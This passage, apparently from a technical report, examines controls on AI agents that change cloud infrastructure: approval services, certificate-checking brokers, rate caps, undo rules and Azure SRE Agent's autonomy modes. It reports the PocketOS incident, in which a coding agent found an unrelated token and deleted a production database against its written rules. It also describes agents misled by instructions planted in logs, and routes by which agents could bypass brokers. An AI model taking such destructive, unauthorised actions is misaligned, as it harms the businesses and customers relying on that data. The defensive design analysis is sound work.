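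The agent in this design still receives a short-lived token and makes the call itself. Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over an agent holding a token for reading metrics cannot move on to the database, because no database token exists yet. But the attacker could make the agent request one, and the broker would issue it if its policy rated the request as low-risk. A token for editing a firewall group may also permit harmful edits to that group, which a broker can prevent if it makes the call itself.

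The OpenKedge project has developed this stricter version in detail. *OpenKedge* (April 2026) proposes that each approval produce a contract stating the permitted action, the resource and how long the contract is valid. A temporary identity that can do only what the contract permits then makes the change. Two papers from June divide the work between an admission service and a broker.

### How a proposal gets approved

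He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe the admission service. It first turns the agent's request into a typed contract that names the target, the conditions before and after the change, and a way to reverse it. It then gathers evidence, such as metrics, the current configuration and the incident ticket, and computes a digest of that evidence. Next it scores how much harm the change could do:

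consequence = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, P the extra privilege the change requires, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing it, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. Security engineers set the five weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgement. The score, together with the company's policy and local law, determines the level of approval.

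| Level | Example | What approval requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of servers | A person submits the agent's draft |
| 2 | Restarting one stateless service | Automatic policy checks |
| 3 | Adding capacity or reversing a release | Evidence and a vote by validators |
| 4 | Editing a firewall or exporting logs | Evidence, a vote by validators and human signatures |
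| 5 | Deleting audit logs | No agent may do this |

Validators are separate programs that judge whether the change makes sense, and they may use language models. Each one reads the contract and evidence, holds no production credentials, and signs its vote together with the contract and the evidence digest, so nobody can reuse the vote for a different change or for newer evidence. In He and Yu's prototype, two of three validators had to agree, and the security validator could veto. In their example, an agent proposes to open port 22, used for remote login, to the whole internet, and the security validator blocks it.

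Firewall edits are at level 4, so people are still involved in the decision that matters most to the shop. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. He and Yu expect reviewers to do better with a contract, a summary of the evidence and the validators' votes than with a transcript of the agent's reasoning. Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, although their reviewers still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests with the best display.

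He and Yu tested the admission service on 500 contracts, which three engineers had labelled with the correct decision. They ran the set five times on one workstation, with simulated targets. The service chose the same approval route as the engineers 96.8% of the time and reduced human approvals by 68.2%, compared with sending every change to a person. It admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%. If that rate covers all 500 contracts, it amounts to two unsafe changes per run. The harm would depend on what those changes did, since deleting a database is usually worse than restarting a server.

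### The certificate and the eight checks

An approved proposal receives a certificate, which the broker checks just before making the change. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, list its contents:

- an identifier and the contract, which gives the operation, target, parameters, limits and risk level;
- the evidence of the system's state at the time of approval;
- the period of validity and the version of the policy that applied;
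- the revocation epoch, a counter that the company raises to cancel outstanding certificates;
- a nonce, which is a value that the broker accepts only once;
- the name and signature of the admission service.

The broker makes the change only if eight checks all pass:

execute = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy version ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ enforceability

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the 65,536 internal addresses in the range 10.0.0.0/16. The admission service approves, but the company retires the target subnet, a section of its network, before the broker receives the request.

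| Check | What must be true | Result for the firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed the certificate, and nobody has altered it | Pass |
| Match | The request has the same identifier, nonce, operation, target and parameters as the certificate | Pass |
| Time | The certificate is still within its period of validity | Pass |
| Policy version | The company has not changed its policy since approval | Pass |
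| Revocation | The company has not raised the revocation counter since approval | Pass |
| Drift | The live system is close enough to its state at approval | Fail: the subnet has gone |
| Replay | No earlier request has used the nonce | Pass |
| Enforceability | The cloud or a proxy can enforce every limit in the contract | Pass, with a proxy |

The broker rejects the change, creates no credential, and signs a record of the failed check. The agent can propose the change again with fresh evidence. An ordinary role would have allowed the change, because retiring a subnet does not alter the agent's permissions.

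The drift check compares the parts of the system that matter to the contract:

distance(relevant state at approval, relevant state now) ≤ tolerance

Engineers have to decide which parts are relevant. Comparing only the firewall group's rules would miss the retired subnet. They also have to set the tolerance. When He and Yu set it to zero, the broker rejected requests even if only a description or tag had changed, and it refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload.

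The broker queries the live system, so unlike a saved Terraform plan, it can detect changes that someone made by hand. However, the cloud's answer may be slightly out of date, and the system can also change after the query. Creating the credential and making the call take about another 130 milliseconds, based on He and Yu's median figures for AWS.

The two papers describe different certificates. The certificate in the admission paper has no nonce and contains a digest of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. Comparing digests would show that something had changed but not by how much, so the broker would have to obtain the original evidence to apply a tolerance. The two services need a common format before they can work together.

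### Checking the port

Once all the checks pass, the broker requests temporary credentials limited to what the contract allows. For the firewall change, AWS can restrict the credentials to adding inbound rules to one security group. It may not be able to restrict the port or the addresses, so the same credentials could also allow a harmful rule.

| Request made with the temporary credentials | AWS permissions | Proxy |
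|---|---|---|
| Open port 443 to 10.0.0.0/16 in the approved group | Allow | Allow |
| Open port 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 in the approved group | Allow | Refuse |
| Open port 443 to 10.0.0.0/16 in another group | Refuse | Refuse |

The proxy is a program that every such request has to pass through. It reads the port and addresses in the request, compares them with the contract, and forwards the request to AWS only if they agree. In Kubernetes, a program called an admission webhook can inspect requests in a similar way before the cluster accepts a change. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce one of the contract's limits, the enforceability check fails.

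### Closing the other routes

An agent that can reach the control plane by another route can ignore the broker. He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change production without a valid certificate. They assume that the agent has no standing credential for making changes and that the cloud refuses changes from identities outside the broker's path. Ordinary access control has to make both assumptions true.

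On AWS, organisation-wide policies deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker's role or from a session the broker created. Each session carries the certificate's identifier and nonce as tags. Permissions boundaries limit agents to reading evidence and submitting proposals, and only the broker can assume the roles that make changes.

On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts lack the verbs "create", "update", "patch" and "delete" for protected objects. Only the broker's account has them in protected parts of the cluster. A webhook also rejects any protected change unless it carries an identifier and nonce that match a valid certificate in the broker's records.

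These rules also protect against forgotten credentials. The deployment key in Goel's example, left on an agent's machine, would do little harm here because AWS would refuse any high-risk change made with it. But the same rule would block such changes from the key's own deployment pipeline and from engineers working on their own computers. The company has to send those changes through the broker too, or exempt them. If it exempts a pipeline that an agent can start, the agent can again change production through that pipeline. Goel and Yu acknowledge that converting an existing company to this arrangement is complex.

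### Crashes and lost connections

The broker records the nonce as used before it creates a credential, so two copies of the same request cannot both succeed. If it then crashes before calling the cloud, nothing has changed, but the certificate cannot be used again and the agent has to ask for approval again.

A crash during the call is harder to handle because the change may or may not have happened. The broker therefore attaches an idempotency token to the request, an identifier that lets the cloud recognise a repeat. After restarting, the broker uses the token to check whether the change took effect. If the cloud interface offers no reliable way to check, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply again with fresh evidence. That evidence should show, for example, whether the lost request already created a server.

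He and Yu's prototype fetches the revocation counter every five seconds and uses each copy for no longer than that. If a network fault cuts it off from the revocation service, it soon rejects every request. This stops an attacker from isolating the broker to use a cancelled certificate, but it could also stop an agent from repairing the network fault. AWS's permission system instead keeps accepting existing credentials while its control plane is down.

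### Speed and resistance to attack

He and Yu built the broker and ran the tests themselves. They measured its speed in 5,000 trials per configuration, using AWS's live credential service, a live Kubernetes cluster and a live database. The table gives their median times in milliseconds. They estimated each total by adding the time for the extra controls to the time for a direct call, excluding approval time.

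| Configuration | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 12.5 | 85.0 |
| Proxy that checks fixed policies | 21.0 | 93.2 |
| Logging only | 12.7 | 86.1 |
| Certificates without a broker to enforce them | 12.6 | 85.4 |
| Full broker | 40.7 | 221.9 |

The broker added 28.2 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 136.9 on AWS. The AWS total includes 85.3 milliseconds for the drift query and 46.7 for creating the credential. Elsewhere, the paper gives 105.2 milliseconds for creating the credential and about 195 for the whole overhead. Both are about 58 milliseconds higher than the figures in the tables, so a single discrepancy probably explains both differences. Even a delay of 195 milliseconds is negligible for an organization that changes its configuration twenty times a day.

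The broker handled up to 820 requests a second on Kubernetes. On AWS it reached 240 before AWS began refusing to issue more credentials. The design is suitable for infrequent, high-risk changes but too slow for control loops that run in microseconds, according to He and Yu.

He and Yu also tested the broker 1,000 times against each of nine kinds of attack or fault, including forged, altered, reused and revoked certificates. The broker rejected every request it should have rejected. In 50 simulated crashes, it never made the same change twice. They simulated the network failures and database crashes in a test environment to avoid disrupting their live systems.

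A result of 100% in these tests mainly confirms that each check works on the case it was written for. All nine tests concern requests that the broker or its proxy receives, so none covers an agent that calls AWS directly with a forgotten credential, which the proof assumes won't happen. He and Yu compare the broker with the simpler configurations only on speed, so their results don't show how many attacks a well-configured role or a policy-checking proxy would have stopped.

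### How long a cancelled approval stays dangerous

Cancelling a certificate does not cancel credentials that the broker has already created for it. In the worst case, the broker approves a request just before it learns of the cancellation, and the new credential remains valid for its full lifetime.

| Source of delay | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's copy of the revocation counter | 5 s | 5 s |
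| Lifetime of the credential | 60 s | 900 s |
| Longest total exposure | 65 s | 905 s, or about 15 minutes |

The broker began rejecting all cancelled certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most, close to the five-second limit. The Kubernetes total depends on the cluster accepting a request for a 60-second token. If the cluster's minimum were ten minutes, the total would be 605 seconds. On AWS, He and Yu use 900 seconds because it is the shortest lifetime available. The AWS token in Hartman's example, which expires after 60 seconds, would therefore have to be cut off some other way.

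These totals matter only if a credential leaks from the broker or its proxy, since the agent never receives it. A thief with the credential for the firewall change could try to call AWS directly and open the database port in the approved group. AWS would not check the nonce again, and any rule the thief added would remain after the credential expired. The company can reduce this risk by making AWS accept the credential only from the broker's part of the network.

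### Resources that a change creates

He and Yu's certificate covers what the agent requested, but a change can also create a resource with its own permissions. Suppose the broker creates a server for the shop and the cloud attaches an administrator's identity to it by default. The request matched the contract, but an agent that can run commands on the server now has an administrator's permissions.

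Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a separate decision before anyone can use a new resource. AWS already restricts which roles a principal may attach to a server, but they want one rule that also covers credentials, accounts, paid services and new agents. Their broker first keeps the resource in quarantine, for instance by creating the server switched off. It then asks the provider what the resource can actually do. In simplified form, the resource *x* becomes usable only if:

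powers(*x*) are within the limit for this acquisition ∧ safe(resources already active + *x*)

The second condition covers everything active under the same issuer, owner and policy, whichever agent acquired it. A company might allow an agent to read confidential data or to publish outside the company, but not both. Two acquisitions that are harmless separately would then fail the condition in combination. An agent also cannot get around a limit of one worker by registering four free workers under different names. A refunded credential still counts until the provider confirms that it no longer works.

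The broker checks the resource again at activation, in case it has changed. The agent then receives only a reference to the resource, and every protected use needs a single-use permit.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties of this design under eleven assumptions. Several of these are demanding:

- Every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker.
- The provider's evidence is authentic and covers every power that matters, or gives a safe upper limit where a detail is unknown.
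- The broker can recognise when different names belong to the same owner or resource.
- The broker can find out how an interrupted request ended.
- The use of a permit and the action it allows take effect together, so that nothing can change between them.

They also assume that current policy and revocation information is available, that records of payments and reservations are reliable, that the policy rules are correct and always produce an answer, and that the database never stores half a transaction.

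In tests with simulated resources, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang then connected parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, to a pipeline that created containers on a local machine. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. Because no language model chose the actions and no cloud provider took part, the tests show only that the software followed its rules in prepared cases.

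Obtaining the evidence may be the main practical difficulty. Zhu and Wang examined four public protocols for agents and online commerce and one public benchmark. They divided this material into 32 units and checked each for the 39 pieces of information that activation requires. No unit had all 39, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries were unavailable. A company would have to build a reliable way to read the actual powers of each kind of resource from each provider.

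### Bad changes with valid certificates

A certificate does not show that a change is wise. If the shop's agent again blames small servers for the slow checkout, the validators may agree because the metrics show busy servers. The eight checks then pass because nothing has changed since approval, and the broker resizes the servers needlessly. According to He and Yu, the broker will execute a faulty proposal if the admission service approves it.

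Validators are a safeguard only if they can find errors the agent missed. He and Yu require validators to use different models and prompts, but recognise that models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Validators may also read the same misleading evidence as the agent, such as the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs. Signing the evidence proves where it came from, but not that it is true. The company could remove outsiders' text from the logs before the validators read them, as AIOpsShield does for agents.

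A series of changes, each sensible on its own, can also cause harm. He and Yu cite opening a firewall, widening a role, reversing a release and exporting logs. But their formal conditions for approval apply to one contract at a time, without accounting for changes the service approved earlier. Validators might notice the pattern if the evidence includes recent changes. Zhu and Wang's rule of judging each new resource together with those already active would be a stronger model, though extending it to every firewall rule and role would take much more work.

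### The broker as a target

Moving credentials out of many agents and into one service gives attackers a more valuable target. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services. According to Hartman, they took cloud credentials, AI keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He blames the concentration of long-lived credentials in one place and recommends short-lived ones. Short-lived credentials would be less useful once stolen, but an attacker who controlled the broker could keep creating new ones.

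Hartman separates the component that makes decisions from the one that issues credentials so that breaking into one is not enough. This protects the credentials from an attacker who takes over the decision component but cannot sign approvals. It gives less protection against an attacker who controls the issuing component, because he could alter it to skip the approval check. In He and Yu's design, too, an attacker who controlled the broker would not need a certificate to assume the roles that make changes. An attacker who stole the admission service's signing key could produce certificates that the broker would accept.

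A broker is still easier to defend than many agents with standing credentials. The prototype by He and Yu has about 4,200 lines of code, and its checks don't require a language model to interpret logs or tickets. A company can run the broker on an isolated machine and use a separate one for each part of its infrastructure. The company can also apply organisation-wide denials to the broker, so that even a compromised broker cannot delete the order database's backups.

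### Emergency access

If the broker fails, no agent can make changes, and engineers may need to act without it. He and Yu keep emergency access outside the agents' path, with its own login, approval and log. Their proof does not cover changes made this way, and an agent that obtained an emergency credential could bypass all eight checks.

In the admission paper, He and Yu argue instead that emergency changes should go through the same system with narrower permissions, short-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards, because bypassing it loses the evidence needed for accountability. That would work during an ordinary incident, when the admission service and broker are still running.

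Neither paper fully solves the problem of a broken broker. Even the separate emergency procedure relies on the broker to verify the engineer's signature and execute the change. The company therefore needs a credential that works without the broker, such as the administrator's login that AWS recommends keeping in a vault.

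## Agents that act alone where changes are small and reversible

The shop's customers can't pay while an engineer or a broker reviews a repair. The least cautious arrangement avoids this delay by letting the agent repair faults without approval. The company keeps each change small, monitors its effects, and undoes any change that makes things worse.

The main argument for letting agents act alone is speed. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *STRATUS* that a large cluster has hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures, and that engineers can hardly keep up. Much of the work is also routine. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alert at 3:47 a.m. warns that a program is running out of memory, and the remedy is the restart that worked last time. Waiting for an engineer to wake up lengthens the outage, and the newly woken engineer may not read the agent's proposal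 closely.

A repair doesn't always need a correct diagnosis either. Chen and colleagues mention moving work off a faulty machine, rebooting a program and reverting a recent change. Each can restore service before anyone knows the cause.

Reversing a bad change also takes less knowledge than judging it in advance. An approver must predict a change's effects, often from the same misleading evidence that the agent used. After the change, the company can measure its effects. Restoring a server's old settings works equally well whether the bad settings came from a misread metric, a planted log entry or a bug.

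All of this assumes that somebody notices the harm and that undoing the change repairs it. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS raised the alarm within ten minutes, but for more than a day nobody could tell him whether his data could be restored.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a volume (a disk that outlasts the program using it). AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the volume's deletion to 24 April 2026.

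Jer Crane, the founder, wrote a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, just over 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery. Railway gave its own first-hand account afterwards, through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where engineers test changes before they reach customers. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

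Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Much as in the DataTalks.Club case, the provider could restore data that the customer could not.

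When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's later explanation is new text, not a record of how it chose the action, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The written rules against destructive commands that Crane says he had in place did not stop the agent.

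Some later accounts of the incident get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key. But Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and print the request, which went to Railway's address.

### Two ways to delete one volume

Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their systems, already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab describes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* how the company built this delay with Temporal, software for running long, multi-step processes reliably. But when a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, the interface for software, the deletion was immediate and permanent.

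The delay therefore protected people but did not apply to programs. Abdelwahab says that deployment scripts had long relied on the API carrying out each request immediately. That was reasonable when the caller was a script written for one purpose, but an agent can call the same API to carry out a plan it made a few seconds earlier.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware also reported the change.

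Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's power can be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for one project or one environment in a project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. Both may be partly right. A token for staging alone would have protected the production volume, but the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that can only manage domains.

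Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself before any destructive operation. Railway chose a delay instead, which is probably the better protection for deletions because people sometimes confirm things they shouldn't. A deletion confirmed by mistake is final, whereas the delay gives the customer two days to reverse it. Providers can also use both.

Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for this one request. But an agent with the database's password could still connect and erase every row, and a delay on deleting volumes would not prevent that.

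### Limiting and undoing changes

Delayed deletion hides or disconnects a resource, starts a timer, and erases the data only if nobody cancels. It needs an alert, because a deletion that nobody hears about becomes permanent two days later. It also fails if the agent can shorten the delay. A database that goes offline during the waiting period still causes an outage, though a much shorter one than PocketOS had.

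Backups can restore what the delay doesn't protect, such as erased rows. They belong in a separate account, written by an identity that can add copies but not delete old ones. If the shop copies its order database every hour, it can lose up to an hour of orders. It should also practise restoring a copy, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

With versioned configuration, the company keeps every earlier set of infrastructure files and can return to any of them. Doing so restores servers, networks and permissions, but not the data that passed through them. If a faulty release wrote wrong prices into a thousand orders, going back to the old release doesn't correct them.

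A staged rollout applies a change to one server first, then to a tenth of the servers, then to the rest, with a pause at each stage to compare the changed servers with the others. This works well for software releases and server settings. But a slow memory leak may not show up during a ten-minute pause, and some changes can't be staged because they take effect everywhere at once, as a firewall group rule does on every server in the group.

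A monitoring program can detect a failed change faster than a person can. When errors or response times pass a limit, the program can stop the agent and restore the earlier settings. It should be outside the agent's control for the same reasons that the policy files and logs should be.

A company can also limit which actions the agent can request. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a recovery system for applications made of many small services, in which a planning agent can combine only seven types of action. Ordinary software checks each plan and returns a reason if it refuses one, and the agent gets up to three attempts. The system's safety depends on the limited list of actions and the checks, not on trusting the agent.

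A better interface doesn't necessarily reduce the damage from a mistake, though. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) compared different interfaces for agents that configure networks. Interfaces with more of the engineering built in made agents more likely to finish their task but did not change the rate of collateral damage. Keeping each customer's network separate did limit the damage. The study was a pilot with 4 to 20 runs per condition, so it can't rule out a small effect.

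### How many changes an agent makes before someone stops it

Crane complains that Railway's API had no rate limit for destructive operations. A cap on changes per hour is easy to build, and designers can use simple arithmetic to work out when it helps.

Suppose an agent makes *r* changes a minute, and *t* minutes pass before someone stops it. A cap allows at most *c* changes in any hour. Then, at most:

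changes without a cap = r × t

changes with a cap = the smaller of r × t and c × (t ÷ 60, rounded up)

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly decides that a setting is slowing down the checkout, and changes it on another server every ten seconds. It would reach the shop's cap of 12 changes an hour in about two minutes.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Changes without a cap | Changes with a cap |
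|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 12 |
| 8 hours, overnight | 2,880 | 96 |

The cap helps most when a fault starts while everyone is asleep, and makes no difference if someone notices within a minute. Adding an automatic check helps more. If the agent has to wait five minutes after each change while a monitor looks for harm, it stops after one change instead of 96, provided the monitor detects the harm.

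Agents can act much faster than the one in the example. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted files on a developer's computer at that rate, about 466 a second. No person could have stepped in. A cap would have helped only if it counted files rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder.

PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so even a cap of one deletion an hour would not have prevented the loss. Caps work better against damage that builds up through many similar changes, but they also slow an agent down in real emergencies. If 40 servers need a restart, an agent with this cap would have to wait three hours before restarting the last four. The shop could set a high cap for restarts and a low one for network edits.

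### STRATUS and its undo rule

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, is a system of agents that repairs faults in Kubernetes without human help. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, and both have read-only access. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes those that fail.

Chen and colleagues give a precise definition of a safe repair, which they call transactional no-regression. It starts from a measure of how badly the system is doing:

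severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. The repairing agent records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and measures again. If severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with made-up figures:

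| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take a machine out of service and move its work elsewhere | 12, 18, 9 | Keep |
| Upgrade a program | 15, 22, 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty version of a program | 15, 24, 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

The repair in the first row makes the system worse before making it better, so a rule applied to each command separately would have stopped the repair halfway.

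STRATUS keeps a stack of the earlier states of the objects it changes, so that it can undo the changes in reverse order. It refuses or replaces commands that cannot be undone. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks some commands outright, such as deleting a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. Only one agent can make changes at a time.

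From these rules, Chen and colleagues prove that the system is never observably worse than when the repair began. "Observably" refers to what the other agents see between repairs, but in the third row the shop's customers would experience severities of 24 and 30 before the undo. The proof assumes that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard when the change affects an application's own data or a system outside the cluster.

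The severity measure also covers only certain kinds of harm. Unless the company had an alert for open ports, STRATUS would treat opening the database port to the internet as safe and keep the change, because it would set off no alert, break no service commitment and leave every machine healthy.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on repair problems from two test suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also ran it without the undo, and with only one attempt per problem.

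| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undoing failed repairs raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Without the undo, each failed attempt left the system in a worse state for the next one. On ITBench, the undo made no difference. In eight of its problems, restarting the failed programs happened to remove the simulated fault, and Chen and colleagues say restarting may not fix real faults. The evidence that undo improves repairs therefore comes from 13 problems and a model that is now old.

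In *SREGym*, an overlapping team (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate of any agent in the study. The team credits its ability to undo and retry. When its first diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired 61.5% of the faults, but needed about twice as many attempts as when the diagnosis was right. This supports the claim that an agent can repair a fault without understanding it.

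The advantage disappeared when the researchers added noise, which consisted of brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code, using the same model, stayed at about 76%. On 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier test suites, STRATUS repaired 59.0% without noise and 30.8% with it. Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to pursue the first anomaly they see. The undo rule may add to the problem by reversing good repairs, because a brief disturbance can raise severity just as STRATUS measures the result. The study didn't test this possibility or run STRATUS without the undo rule.

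*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, recommends rules that allow an agent's actions to be rolled back, but notes that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### How Azure SRE Agent gains autonomy

Several companies now sell agents for this work, which engineers call site reliability engineering (SRE). Clark and colleagues list AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent among the products. Microsoft documents how customers can give the Azure agent more autonomy in stages.

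The agent starts with read-only access. To let it make changes, the customer assigns its identity roles that cover a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription (an Azure account for billing and access). Microsoft advises starting with a single resource. If the agent lacks a permission during an incident, it can ask an administrator to let it use theirs. According to Microsoft, the agent goes back to its own identity after that one operation.

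A separate setting controls whether the agent needs approval to change infrastructure. In Review mode the agent proposes each change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and trusted recurring tasks. Customers should watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds they consistently approve.

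That advice depends on how carefully people review the agent's actions before approving them. Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, in which case a month of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. A customer could also check how often the repairs worked and whether anyone had to reverse one.

The defaults are less cautious than the advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. If someone gives the agent permission to make changes and then adds a plan without checking that setting, the agent acts alone. According to Microsoft's documentation for an earlier preview, the agent needed approval for any action it took on a user's behalf.

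In every mode, the agent refuses all delete and remove commands, and all commands for Key Vault, Azure's secrets store. It also does not modify resources that an administrator has locked as read-only. Refusing delete commands would have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Railway's own agent instead prepares destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect, according to Abdelwahab.

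However, Review mode requires approval only for infrastructure operations. Unless the customer adds further controls, the agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, even though an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than a restart.

### What undo can restore

Whether an agent should act alone depends on what would be left over after the company reversed its mistake. The shop could sort its agent's possible mistakes like this:

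| Mistake | What the shop can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing a healthy server | The old size | Payments that failed during the restart |
| Installing a faulty release | The earlier release | Wrong orders already in the database |
| Deleting a volume, with a 48-hour delay | All the data, if someone notices in time | The outage |
| Deleting a database that has hourly backups elsewhere | Everything up to the last backup | Up to an hour of missing orders |
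| Opening the database port to everyone | The closed port | Any copies that outsiders made |
| Issuing an administrator's token to a stranger | The old list of valid tokens | Whatever the stranger did, including any new users |
| Printing a password in a public log | Future security, with a new password | Everything the old password exposed |
| Destroying the only key to an encrypted archive | Nothing | An archive that nobody can read |

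In the first four rows, the shop still has what it needs for a repair, and preparation makes a large difference. With a delay and a separate backup, PocketOS would have had an afternoon of disruption instead of a lost database. Preparation also helps with encryption keys, because a provider can impose a waiting period before destroying one.

Mistakes that let outsiders in are different, because part of the harm happens on computers that the shop doesn't control.

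### Why access changes are the hardest case

Automatic rollback depends on a visible symptom, and giving someone access rarely causes one. Sales continue, the servers are healthy, and the partner who complained can now connect, so the change looks like a success. The shop might not find out about the intruder for weeks, if at all.

Keeping changes small doesn't help much either. An intruder needs only one token or one exposed server, so a staged rollout that stops after the first server may stop too late. A cap of 12 changes an hour still allows the one change an attacker needs, and an attacker who plants instructions in a log will ask for that change first.

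Undoing the change may also leave the intruder with access. The stack in STRATUS records what the agent did, so the agent could remove the token it issued. But the stack has no record of the users, keys and start-up scripts that the intruder created with that token. An engineer would have to go through the logs, replace every credential the intruder could have read, and perhaps rebuild some servers. This can take far longer than the approval that the company skipped.

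A delay would protect the shop only if it came before the access took effect, because access becomes useful and dangerous at the same time. With deletions, the user sees the result immediately and only the permanent removal waits, so the delay requires little more than storage. Making a delivery partner wait a day for a port would give up the speed that justified letting the agent act alone.

Defenders of autonomy can partly answer this by letting access expire. Much less can go wrong if the agent can open the port only to a registered partner and only for 30 minutes. But most of that protection comes from the register, where people approved each partner in advance, so the agent acts alone only within a decision they already made. Expiry by itself is weak, since 30 minutes may be enough to copy a database.

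The case for letting an agent act alone is much stronger when it removes access than when it grants it. Closing a port is easy to reverse, and so is disabling a token if the agent suspends it rather than deleting it. Speed also matters during an attack. But the agent could lock out the wrong people, and an attacker might plant log entries to make it suspend the engineers responding to the attack. The organization should therefore keep at least one emergency login that the agent can't suspend. It could then reasonably let the agent remove access by itself and send every request to grant access to a person or a broker.

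Azure SRE Agent doesn't quite divide actions by whether they are small and reversible. It refuses deletions, many of which a customer could reverse, but Microsoft gives the command that assigns roles as an example of what the agent can run. In Autonomous mode, only the permissions of the agent's identity would then prevent a misleading log entry from leading the agent to make someone an administrator. A customer who wants the agent to restart programs at night should give it an identity without permission to assign roles.

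## How far an agent's own judgement can be relied on

The better an agent's judgement, the fewer controls a company has to enforce on it. If agents almost never made a bad change, the shop could give its agent an engineer's role and do without the playbooks, the broker and most of the approvals. But something other than the agent has to check or undo its changes if agents often make bad ones.

An agent's judgement here covers three abilities: choosing the correct change, ignoring instructions an outsider has planted, and staying within the authority its owner gave it. A model can improve at one and get worse at another, as OpenAI found with a model it decided in September 2026 not to release.

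### Whether the change is correct

In 2025, researchers mostly tested agents on demonstration applications with one fault at a time. STRATUS with GPT-4o repaired nine of 13 faults from AIOpsLab, and by 2026 the best result on SREGym, a similar benchmark, was 78.5%. Newer tests are harder and check more than whether the alarm has stopped.

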